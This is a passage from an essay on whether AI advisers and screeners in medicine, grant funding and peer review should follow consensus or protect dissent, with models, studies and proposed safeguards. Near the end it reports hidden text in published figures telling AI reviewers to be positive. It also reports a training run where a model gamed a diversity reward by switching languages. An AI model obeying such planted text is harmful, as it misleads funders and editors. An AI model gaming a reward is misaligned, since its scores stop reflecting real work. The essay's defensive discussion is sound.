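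Public services also have to be predictable. Two people with the same symptoms, or the same claim to a benefit, should get the same answer whichever day they ask. When an answer follows a published guideline, a patient or a journalist can look up the guideline and challenge it. If a model's answer departed from published guidance, an official would have much less to cite in its defense.

These arguments are strong when people must act on the answer and a real consensus exists. They are little help in deciding which research a society should pay for, because a funder is trying to find out things nobody knows yet.

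### Why a community needs dissent

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of dissent in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that a silenced opinion may be true, or may contain the part of the truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to answer it come to hold the accepted view as a prejudice and forget the reasons for it.

Mill's point about forgotten reasons applies to an AI adviser. Doctors who hear only the recommendation, year after year, may be slow to notice when the evidence behind it changes. Mill was writing about suppression, though, and neither giving the standard view nor refusing a grant is censorship.

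Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, added an argument about how researchers divide their work. In "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990), Kitcher showed that a field can do better if some of its members pursue a theory that everyone considers less likely. Suppose ten teams face two rival theories, and all agree that theory A has a 70 per cent chance of being right and theory B a 30 per cent chance. If a theory is right, each team working on it has a 40 per cent chance of establishing it. The field's chance of success is then

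0.7 × (1 − 0.6^a) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.6^b)

where a and b are the numbers of teams working on each theory. If all ten teams work on A, the field succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. If four of them switch to B, it succeeds about 93 per cent of the time. The tenth team on A adds almost nothing, because nine others would probably have found the answer anyway.

Kitcher also noticed that ambition can produce this division without a planner. With all ten teams on A, each has about a 7 per cent chance of getting the credit. A team that moved to B alone would have a 12 per cent chance. But an AI adviser could undo this. If each team asked which theory was more likely and followed the answer, all ten would work on A, and the field would be worse off even though the advice was accurate.

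The argument doesn't justify funding every unlikely idea. If B had one chance in a thousand, moving even one team to it would lower the field's chance of success.

Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, published computer models in 2007 and 2010 in which scientists learn from one another's results and each uses whichever of two methods currently looks better. Communities in which everyone saw every result settled on a method faster than less connected ones, but they chose the worse method more often.

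Early bad luck explains much of this. Suppose a new treatment works 60 per cent of the time and the old one 50 per cent. In a first trial of ten patients, the new treatment will help four or fewer about 17 per cent of the time. If every doctor hears of such a result and gives up on the treatment, nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If some doctors haven't heard, or are stubborn, they keep trying the treatment and can collect that evidence.

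Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in samples of stomach tissue, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right.

How often this happens is open to dispute. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor showed in 2017 that Zollman's effect appears mainly when the problem is hard, with few scientists, small studies and little difference between the methods. These conditions hold for many frontier questions but not for most of medicine. Designers of AI research systems still take the danger seriously. In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) let their AI agents share findings at periodic conferences, so that the agents have time to test different approaches before seeing which is ahead.

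### What happens when funders share a model

An unorthodox researcher can usually apply to more than one funder. Suppose there are three, and each wrongly rejects a sound unorthodox proposal 30 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three reject it

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 per cent

of the time. If all three adopt the verdict of one model that makes the same share of errors, they all reject it 30 per cent of the time. If they follow the model on half of such proposals and judge the rest independently, the figure is about 16 per cent.

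Having independent funders also raises a bad proposal's chance of being funded. If each funder mistakenly backs a worthless proposal 10 per cent of the time, at least one of three independent funders will back it 27 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent if they all make the same decision. The case for independent funders therefore depends on whether missing a discovery is usually worse than wasting a grant. That seems true for small grants to early-stage research.

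A more accurate model may not make up for the loss of independence, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their model, two firms each hire one person, choosing in random order, but the argument also works for two funders who each back one proposal. The small example below uses invented numbers.

1. There are three proposals, and only one will succeed. Each funder's own reviewers rank it first 60 per cent of the time, and second or third 20 per cent of the time each. A shared model does better, ranking it first 70 per cent of the time and second or third 15 per cent each.
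2. If both funders use the model, they back its top two choices. The good proposal gets money 85 per cent of the time.
3. If both use their own reviewers, the funder that chooses first picks the good proposal 60 per cent of the time. When it doesn't, the other funder's independent ranking finds it 70 per cent of the time. The good proposal gets money 60 + 0.4 × 70 = 88 per cent of the time.
4. Even so, each funder does better by using the model, whatever the other one does. If both use it and one goes back to its own reviewers, that funder's chance of backing the good proposal falls from 42.5 to 40.5 per cent.

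Both funders therefore choose the model, and together they back fewer good proposals than before. The gain from independence comes from the funder that chooses second, which gets its own first choice instead of the runner-up on a shared list.

The loss in this example is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that the loss is also limited in a more general version of the model, with any number of firms and sources of advice. If every ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one, the firms' choices are together worth at least half of what the best combination of advice would achieve. If rankings can break that condition without restriction, the loss has no limit.

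The condition is reasonable for ordinary proposals but most doubtful for those that contradict a field's mistaken theory. A model that has learned the theory may usually rank such a proposal below one that extends it, and the reassuring result doesn't cover that case.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Funders could each buy a different model, but this helps only if the models' errors differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of this, found that they often don't. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33 per cent. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

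Some of that agreement is harmless, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others and people would choose it too, though the study did not compare the models with people on these questions. But the researchers also simulated hiring with real CVs and found a large practical effect. Each of 20 firms interviewed its top quarter of applicants. When the firms used a variety of models, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the firms had chosen independently. Some of those CVs were probably a poor match for the job, since all the firms were filling the same post.

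Some of the same study's results favour shared models. When firms could hire only one person each and moved down their lists as candidates accepted other jobs, the applicants who found work did better if every firm used the same model, because the top-ranked applicants had several offers to choose from. Firms hired the best people when they used the latest model from each AI company. Those models' errors were more alike than those of a random selection of models, but in that setting their accuracy mattered more than variety.

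Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers and found that each grader underrated models more accurate than itself. When a grader has the wrong answer to a question, it marks the right answer as a mistake. An AI reviewer that shares a field's error would likewise judge a proposal that corrects the error to be wrong.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured agreement in forecasting, which is closer to what government analysts do. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probability of 568 events, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A standard formula turns such a correlation r into a number of independent opinions:

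effective opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Three models with a correlation of r = 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent sources, compared with about 2.1 for three people with r = 0.2. A ministry that consulted all three models would learn little more than by consulting one.

The figure of 0.77 probably overstates the problem. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Two forecasters who gave every event a 50 per cent chance would then have perfectly correlated errors, because they faced the same outcomes. The human range comes from other research, which may have measured errors differently.

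Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people on Metaculus, a forecasting website, after ChatGPT's release, and found none. But the test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and forecasters on Metaculus are unusually skilled. Even if people don't absorb the models' errors, institutions that let models make their decisions will make the same errors whenever their models do.

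### Should the answer depend on the task?

One natural proposal is that AI systems should follow the consensus when they give advice and look for variety when they help to select research. On the numbers in Kitcher's example, a doctor who must treat patients today according to theory A or theory B should always use A, and will be right 70 per cent of the time. A service that gave A to six patients in ten and B to the other four, the division that worked well for the research teams, would be right only 54 per cent of the time. The same beliefs lead to different choices because patients need the best current answer, while a research field needs only one of its teams to succeed.

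The proposal is right about these two cases, but many institutional tasks combine them. A peer reviewer has to check whether a proof is valid or a sample is large enough, and most people would want every reviewer to apply the same standards to those checks. The reviewer also has to judge whether the work matters, and sensible people differ on that. The AAAI results suggest that current systems are better suited to checking than to judging importance. A conference could use one model to look for errors in every paper and leave judgements of importance to many different people.

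In grant selection, too, a funder can reasonably use a shared standard to reject a proposal that exceeds the budget or lacks ethical approval, but it needs more care with judgements of risk. Asaria and colleagues had three AI judges score their agents' proposals, and the one assessing whether a proposal was "a bet worth taking" gave scores about twelve points lower, out of 100, than the judges of method and value. They point out that either bold proposals were scarce or the judge was too harsh. A funder that only added up such scores wouldn't know which explanation was right.

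Whether government analysis should follow the consensus depends on the decision. A finance ministry needs one defensible forecast for its budget. Officials planning for a pandemic need to hear about the outcome that most experts think unlikely, because they may prepare for the wrong emergency if a model gives them only the central view.

The answer depends on how many institutions follow the consensus, as well as on the type of task. One foundation that always backs the consensus does little harm if twenty others don't, but the same policy at a country's only funder could close off a line of research. An institution therefore has to know which AI systems others in its field are using before it can decide.

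### When the consensus is moving, disputed or missing

The ulcer case shows how hard the choice can be for medical advice. By the early 1990s, trials had found that antibiotics could cure many ulcers. In 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended them for ulcer patients infected with the bacterium H. pylori. In 1993, a patient who asked a system that followed the standard advice would probably have heard about drugs that reduce stomach acid, and might have taken them for years.

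A system that recommended treatments before the guidelines did would more often make the opposite mistake of recommending ones that don't work, since many treatments that look promising in early trials fail in larger ones. A better answer in 1993 would have given the standard treatment, mentioned the trials of antibiotics, and told the patient to discuss them with a doctor. This is still deference, but to all the evidence rather than a one-line summary of it. A health service would also have to decide what "consensus" means, because specialists often change their minds before the official guideline changes.

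In contested social science, there may be no consensus for an AI system to follow. If a minister asks whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state, the system should report that 73 teams analysed the same data and disagreed. A majority view wouldn't settle the question, because it may reflect which school of thought has hired more professors. An institution can ask a model to set out the disagreement and say which choices of method produce which results. For scoring research, Thelwall and colleagues recommend instructions that favour no paradigm, though someone still has to decide what neutral instructions would say.

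Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, imagine a researcher who wants to study how AI news systems serve a language with few speakers. The project has no dataset or agreed measure of success to draw on, while a rival's similar study of English has both, along with early results. A review panel could reasonably call the English project more feasible, but if panels always do, the smaller language will remain little studied because it lacks earlier research.

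An AI reviewer trained on published text could make this worse without any prejudice against the language, because one project would have a great deal of published support and the other almost none. A lack of published support can mean that experts have rejected an idea or that nobody has studied it, and a funder should treat those cases very differently. A thin literature can be the best reason to fund a study, but it is a reason for caution when giving advice. A clinic, for example, shouldn't state as fact that a traditional remedy works merely because a community trusts it.

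### Who answers for a sound idea wrongly refused?

A failed project leaves a record of the funder's mistake, but when a funder rejects a sound project, usually nobody finds out, because the research never takes place. CRANE's applicants got a new review because news of the tool came out within weeks, while the proposals could still be read and the money was available. If the tool had only advised a hurried official who nearly always agreed with it, there might have been no news story and no second review.

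Scientists have long argued about who is responsible when AI does part of the work. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) presents opposing views from four groups, with replies. All four hold people responsible, but they disagree about how much of the work people may hand over to AI.

Eric Schulz and co-authors compare a language model to a knowledgeable research assistant and see no need for new rules. They would let an AI system choose research topics if it had proved good at doing so. Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman would leave that choice to people, however capable the system became. They argue that the choice of problems depends on human values, which change over time, and that only people can be accountable for it. They also want human understanding to remain a goal of basic science.

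Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West call science a social process and think reviewers abandon their duty when they have a machine write a peer review. They warn that if scientists everywhere ask one or a few models for hypotheses, they may keep getting similar ones. Marco Marelli and co-authors take a middle position. They want scientists to disclose their use of AI and answer for the results, and they expect that a ban would only lead scientists to hide their use.

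The groups wrote before AI systems began to settle famous open problems, and that progress has weakened some of their arguments more than others. Bender and co-authors expected specialised tools to beat language models at most scientific tasks, which now looks much less likely. Botvinick and Gershman's argument is unaffected because it doesn't depend on what AI can do. The ICML case gives Marelli and co-authors some support, since hundreds of reviewers broke a promise not to use AI, but it also shows that a conference can catch and punish some of those who do.

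Schulz and co-authors' condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because a system's record of fruitful choices would cover only the outcomes of projects it selected. To learn whether it was refusing good ideas, a funder would have to support some of the projects it refused and see how they turned out.

The four groups mostly discuss scientists who publish work made with AI. Their principle works well there because the author's name is on the paper and readers can find mistakes in it. It works less well when a funder uses AI to help decide which applications to refuse. The funder should answer for each refusal, since it chose the tool and set the threshold, and the applicant has no relationship with the developer. For that to mean anything, applicants have to know that a model was involved and be able to ask a person to review the decision.

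However, no single funder can be held accountable for errors that coincide across funders. In the example with three funders, each wrongly rejects 30 per cent of sound unorthodox proposals whether or not they share a model, so an audit of any one funder would show no change. But sharing a model raises the proportion of these proposals that all three reject from 2.7 to 30 per cent. Only a body that can see several funders' decisions together could notice this increase. In Britain, the most natural choice would be UKRI, which brings together seven research councils and also funds CRANE.

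## Which safeguards keep room for unorthodox work?

The easiest safeguard is to change the prompt. In the earlier example, sharpening cut a minority view from 10 per cent of a model's answers to 1.2 per cent, so a user who asked the question five times would have only about a 6 per cent chance of seeing it. If the user instead asks once for five different answers, the model has to give others besides its most likely one.

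### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues traced some of the sharpening to raters' preference for familiar text and developed a prompting method, Verbalized Sampling, to counter it. The prompt asks for, say, five responses and the probability of each. They argue that a model asked for a joke about coffee will most likely give one particular joke, but a model asked for several jokes with their probabilities will most likely give a spread close to what it learned before post-training. A user who wants rarer material can ask only for responses with a probability below, say, 1 per cent.

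When asked 100 times to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet answered "California" 95 times and named only two states in all. With Verbalized Sampling, it answered "California" five times in 100 and named 20 states. The table gives averages over several models, with diversity on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
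| Diversity of stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Diversity of jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Share of all valid answers found | 10% | 64% | 67% |
| Share of answers that were valid | 100% | 96% | 96% |

Most of the gain comes from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that also asking for probabilities can reduce the variety of answers. On a set of simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of the valid answers within 100 attempts when the prompt simply asked for all of them, compared with 77.6 per cent with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt.

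In Zhang and colleagues' test of 300 questions, factual accuracy held up, at 33 per cent with the method against 31 per cent for a direct request. Quality may not hold up as well. *Creative Priming* (2026) tried the method on newer models and told them to draw on their less likely responses. An AI judge's score for GPT-5.4 fell from 89.7 to 85.2, and for the smaller GPT-5-nano from 90.6 to 83.2. Some of that drop could reflect the judge's bias towards typical text.

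The method addresses the third claim, that AI ideas lack diversity, and it helps a little with the first, because a reader who gets five answers may see that a minority view exists. But results on jokes and lists of states may not carry over to hypotheses, and the method can't restore a view that post-training has left the model unable to express. Somebody also has to choose among the answers, and may well pick the most familiar idea.

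### Rewarding variety during training

A prompt only works if somebody thinks to use it. Developers could instead change what training rewards, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. In their method, DARLING, the model writes eight responses to a prompt, and a classifier groups the ones that mean the same thing. Each response then earns

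reward = quality × share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning

Suppose seven of the eight responses share one idea and have a quality of 0.9, while the eighth has a different idea and a quality of 0.3. Each of the seven differs from only one of the other seven responses, so it earns 0.9 × 1/7, or about 0.13. The eighth differs from all the others, so it earns the full 0.3. Training therefore makes the unusual idea more likely, and its advantage shrinks as it becomes common.

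Before further training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave 5.3 distinct answers per prompt on a standard test. Training for quality alone cut that to 2.1, while DARLING raised it slightly, to 5.5. A 70-billion-parameter model gave 3.0 distinct answers before further training, 2.3 after quality-only training and 4.3 after DARLING. AI judges also preferred DARLING's answers on most tests. On difficult general requests, though, the smaller model scored 31.1 per cent with DARLING and 33.9 per cent with quality-only training, a difference close to the margin of error.

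The mathematics results are the most convincing because a program checked the answers. Compared with training for quality alone, DARLING raised two Qwen models' success rates by 3.5 and 1.9 percentage points on a single attempt, and by 7.6 and 10.2 points within 128 attempts. In these tests, variety helped the search without reducing accuracy.

The researchers also tried measuring variety by wording instead of meaning. On mathematics problems, the model earned the bonus by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

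DARLING can raise diversity, and perhaps novelty, but whether it protects unorthodox answers depends on the quality score. It multiplies quality by diversity, so an answer that the judge scores zero for quality still gets zero, however different it is. This is harmless when the judge is a proof checker, but when the judge is a model of human taste, it can remove the answers a dissenter would want kept.

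AI judges trained on experts' ratings, like the one that learned from the hypothesis survey, recognise novelty better than untrained ones, but training them takes a great deal of expert time and they reproduce the experts' tastes. One partial remedy, which still needs testing, would be to train a judge to predict how much reviewers will disagree as well as their average rating. A proposal that four reviewers rate 5, 5, 5 and 5 has the same average as one they rate 9, 9, 1 and 1, but the second is much more likely to be interesting, and a funder could send it for human review.

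### Why different models still agree

An institution that distrusts one model can add a second from another company. How much this helps depends on two quantities, which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) separate in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. If two models each accept a share p of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), then

share of false claims that both accept = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

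Suppose p, each model's error rate, is 20 per cent. With a correlation of 0.36, both models accept 9.8 per cent of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 per cent. Halving each model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2 per cent, so accuracy matters more than independence here.

Gorbett and colleagues measured those correlations for pairs of models from the same family and from different families. They tested 15 open-weight models, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity in two ways. With the first, same-family pairs jointly accepted 9.8 per cent of false claims, compared with 8.9 per cent for mixed pairs. With the second, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9 per cent compared with 8.4. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so an institution would do better to test particular pairs than to choose by brand.

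Models from different companies can make the same mistakes, because the companies train on much of the same text and use similar post-training, and because some wrong answers are plausible. Among the 71 models that Kim and colleagues compared on one set of questions, pairs from the same developer agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than pairs from different developers, other things being equal. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions they both missed, though neither company had announced a connection.

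Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges assessed 1,000 items but provided only about as much information as 2.2 independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

The outlook for unorthodox work is worse than these averages suggest. Suppose two models each wrongly reject 80 per cent of the sound proposals that contradict their field's main theory. Even if their errors are independent, they will both reject the same 64 per cent of these proposals. A second model helps most when each model is already fairly accurate.

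Gorbett and colleagues offer a simple check that needs no expert. An institution gives both models a statement and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models label both statements true, they share an error. But the check finds only contradictions, so two models that consistently classified light as particles, and not waves, would pass it.

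MoltJournal, a preprint server where AI agents submit and review papers, draws each review panel from different model families where possible, according to Torres's (2026) newsletter summary in *No. 036*. It has no editor-in-chief, and anyone can download a log of every review and decision. The log may be more useful than the mixed panels, since outsiders can use it to check whether those panels disagree more than panels from a single family would.

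### Agents told to question shared assumptions

A panel's instructions can also require dissent. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, describe Station, an environment where six agents from three developers choose their own research directions. Every 50 rounds, each agent must stop and answer a reflection prompt. For one of these prompts, the agent is supposed to identify what "everyone is relying on without questioning" and then challenge at least one such assumption by experiment.

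The researchers gave Station the questions behind three recent conference papers and withheld the answers. Station recovered 63 per cent of the papers' findings, compared with 14 to 21 per cent for the other systems. On one task, the figure fell from 76 to 58 per cent when the researchers removed both the reflections and a supervisor agent that makes the other agents stick to a direction for at least 60 rounds.

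This is weak evidence for assigned dissent. The test removed two mechanisms at once, and the question about assumptions is one of eleven reflection prompts. If the system picked them evenly, about eight of the 92 analysed reflections would have used it. Du and Chung don't credit the mix of models either, and GPT-5.5 wrote every reflection, whichever model the agent normally ran on. The score also counts findings that human reviewers had already admired. When an author of one of the papers rated 24 of the agents' other proposals, 75 per cent got 1 or 2 out of 5.

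Asaria and colleagues run a society of AI agents in which dissent is a permanent role. "Mavericks" avoid approaches that others have taken, and "skeptics" apply for computing time to replicate or refute earlier results. Skeptics never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check, which should make it harder for them to drift into agreement. The designers have not yet compared this arrangement with a simpler one that uses the same computing power.

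Research on people gives a reason for caution about telling a model to object. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a group member who really disagreed prompted more original thinking than one playing devil's advocate. A model told to object will always find something to say, so its users may learn to ignore it. Asaria and colleagues' version at least requires the skeptic to win funding and run an experiment, which takes computing time but produces evidence. Their version is meant to counter entrenchment, and it can also widen the range of ideas.

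### Human judgement first, and a right of appeal

Reviewers who see an AI score before forming their own opinion may adopt the score instead of judging for themselves. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82 per cent when the suggestion was correct to 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

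A funder can prevent some of the AI's influence on reviewers by making them record a score and a reason before they see the AI's. They may then change their score, but the first one stays on file, so the funder can see how often reviewers move towards the AI's score and whether they do so more for unusual proposals. This guards against entrenchment by keeping some independent opinions in the process, but it gives up most of the time that AI was supposed to save. A funder that can't spare the time for every proposal could do this for a random tenth and still learn how strong the influence is.

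A right to appeal to a person lets applicants challenge a decision after it is made. European data protection law already lets people contest some fully automated decisions, though it isn't clear how far this covers grants. The person hearing the appeal should read the proposal before seeing the AI's verdict, or they may only repeat it. Appeals also favour confident applicants with time to spare. Funders can find errors that nobody complained about by also having people reread a random sample of refused proposals.

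### Lotteries, reserved money and null results

In a partial lottery, a funder accepts the best proposals outright, rejects the weakest and draws lots among the rest. With 100 proposals and 20 grants, for example, it could fund the top ten and draw ten more from the next 30, so each of those 30 would have a one-in-three chance.

When funders share a model, lotteries can restore some of the independence that the model took away. If the model ranks an unorthodox proposal 25th at three such funders, all three refuse it without a lottery. If each funder holds its own draw, the proposal has a 70 per cent chance of at least one grant. Proposals ranked 11th to 20th lose out, because their chance at each funder drops from certainty to a third. That loss is small if rankings near the funding cutoff are mostly noise, and the weak agreement between grant reviewers suggests that they often are.

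New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for its Explorer Grants since 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation and the British Academy have also drawn lots between proposals of similar merit. These schemes show that lotteries are workable, but whether they lead to bolder research is much less clear. Asaria and colleagues plan a lottery among their agents near the funding line, to stop early winners from accumulating advantages. A lottery does not help a proposal that an AI tool has already put in the bottom 60.

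Reserved funds can reach those proposals. A funder could set aside, say, 5 per cent of its budget for approaches that most of the field considers unlikely, and ask reviewers only whether the project would give a clear answer. Kitcher's argument about dividing a field's work supports this, provided the approach has a reasonable chance of being right. Applicants may, however, learn to describe ordinary projects as unorthodox. The best evidence is more about tolerating failure than about supporting unorthodox work. A 2011 study by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives long, flexible grants, with similarly accomplished biologists on ordinary grants. The institute's biologists produced far more highly cited papers, and also more flops. The study matched scientists instead of assigving grants at random, so some of the gap may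 reflect who was chosen.

Publishing null results changes the literature that later models are trained on. Some journals accept Registered Reports, for which they decide whether to publish a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues found that 44 per cent of Registered Reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96 per cent of ordinary papers. Part of the difference may come from researchers using the format for riskier ideas. Even so, Registered Reports would give a model much more realistic training data on how often hypotheses fail. This safeguard addresses the first and fourth claims, but slowly, and editors have to find reviewers for the extra papers.

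### An audit with disguised successes

An institution could test its own AI system for bias against unorthodox work by submitting ideas that experts once rejected and later accepted. None of the measures above checks for this bias. In a related test of human reviewers, published in 1982, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted 12 published psychology articles, under invented names and institutions, to the journals that had printed them. The journals recognised three and rejected eight of the other nine.

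An audit of an AI screening tool could go as follows.

1. Collect about 60 sound ideas that reviewers rejected as unorthodox and that later succeeded. Famous ones, such as the bacterial cause of ulcers, are nearly useless because the model knows how they ended. A funder's own archive of refused applications is a better source, with the applicants' permission, especially if the success came after the model's training data ended.
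2. Match each with three others from the same field and period: an orthodox idea that succeeded, an orthodox one that failed, and an unorthodox one that failed. Without the failures, a tool that passed anything strange would look excellent.
3. Have one editor rewrite all 240 as proposals of the same length and style, using only evidence available at the time. The editor changes names, dates and incidental details, and a specialist checks that the science survives.
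4. In a fresh session, ask the model whether it recognises each case. Drop any case it can identify, along with its three matches.
5. Put the proposals through the normal screening process several times each, mixed with real ones. Give a sample to human reviewers who have agreed in advance that some of their proposals may be tests.
6. Calculate

 novelty penalty = pass rate of orthodox successes − pass rate of unorthodox successes

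If 70 per cent of orthodox successes pass and 45 per cent of unorthodox ones do, the penalty is 25 percentage points. With 60 cases in each group, the margin of error is about 17 points, so the penalty is probably real. With 20 in each group, it is about 30 points, so the audit would be inconclusive. The funder should also compare unorthodox successes with unorthodox failures. If both pass equally often, the tool doesn't separate good unorthodox work from bad, and a lower threshold would only admit more of both.

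The human results matter because a tool with a penalty of 25 points would be an improvement on a panel with a penalty of 40. The funder should decide beforehand how it will respond to a large penalty, for example by requiring a person to read anything the tool would reject. If several funders ran the same cases, they could also count how many sound ideas every one of them refused.

The audit has three weaknesses. It includes only ideas that eventually proved right, so it misses any that everyone abandoned for good. Writing 240 convincing proposals would take specialists months. Disguising an idea may also make it harder to follow, though this would affect the matched cases too.

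### What the rules on AI in review cover

Most rules on AI in review protect confidentiality. In June 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, and that December the US National Science Foundation told reviewers not to upload proposals to tools it had not approved. UKRI's 2024 policy also barred assessors from using generative AI, and two years later UKRI announced its own AI-assisted assessment. The journal *Science* told reviewers that writing reviews with AI could breach a manuscript's confidentiality.

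A few rules go further. The publisher Elsevier warned reviewers that AI could produce biased conclusions, but didn't specify a bias against new ideas. ICML's 2026 rules let some reviewers use a model to understand a paper or polish their prose, but not to identify the paper's strengths and weaknesses. In principle, this leaves people to judge novelty. A 2025 NIH rule concerns the applicant's originality. The agency won't treat an application that AI substantially developed as the applicant's own idea.

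None of these rules requires anyone to check whether an AI system marks down unfamiliar work. A funder could run a screening tool on its own secure computers, satisfy every confidentiality rule, and still reject most of the sound proposals that contradict a field's main theory.

A rule aimed at this problem could require funders to publish the tool's instructions, its rejection threshold and its audit results. Torres's newsletter describes a protein-design competition that published the prompt its AI used to choose entries for laboratory testing. However, applicants will write for published prompts, and some authors already try to manipulate AI reviewers. Torres cites a *Retraction Watch* report that a researcher had found hidden text in published figures telling AI reviewers to be positive. A funder would therefore have to strip hidden text from proposals before the model reads them, and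 keep its audit cases secret so that it could reuse them.
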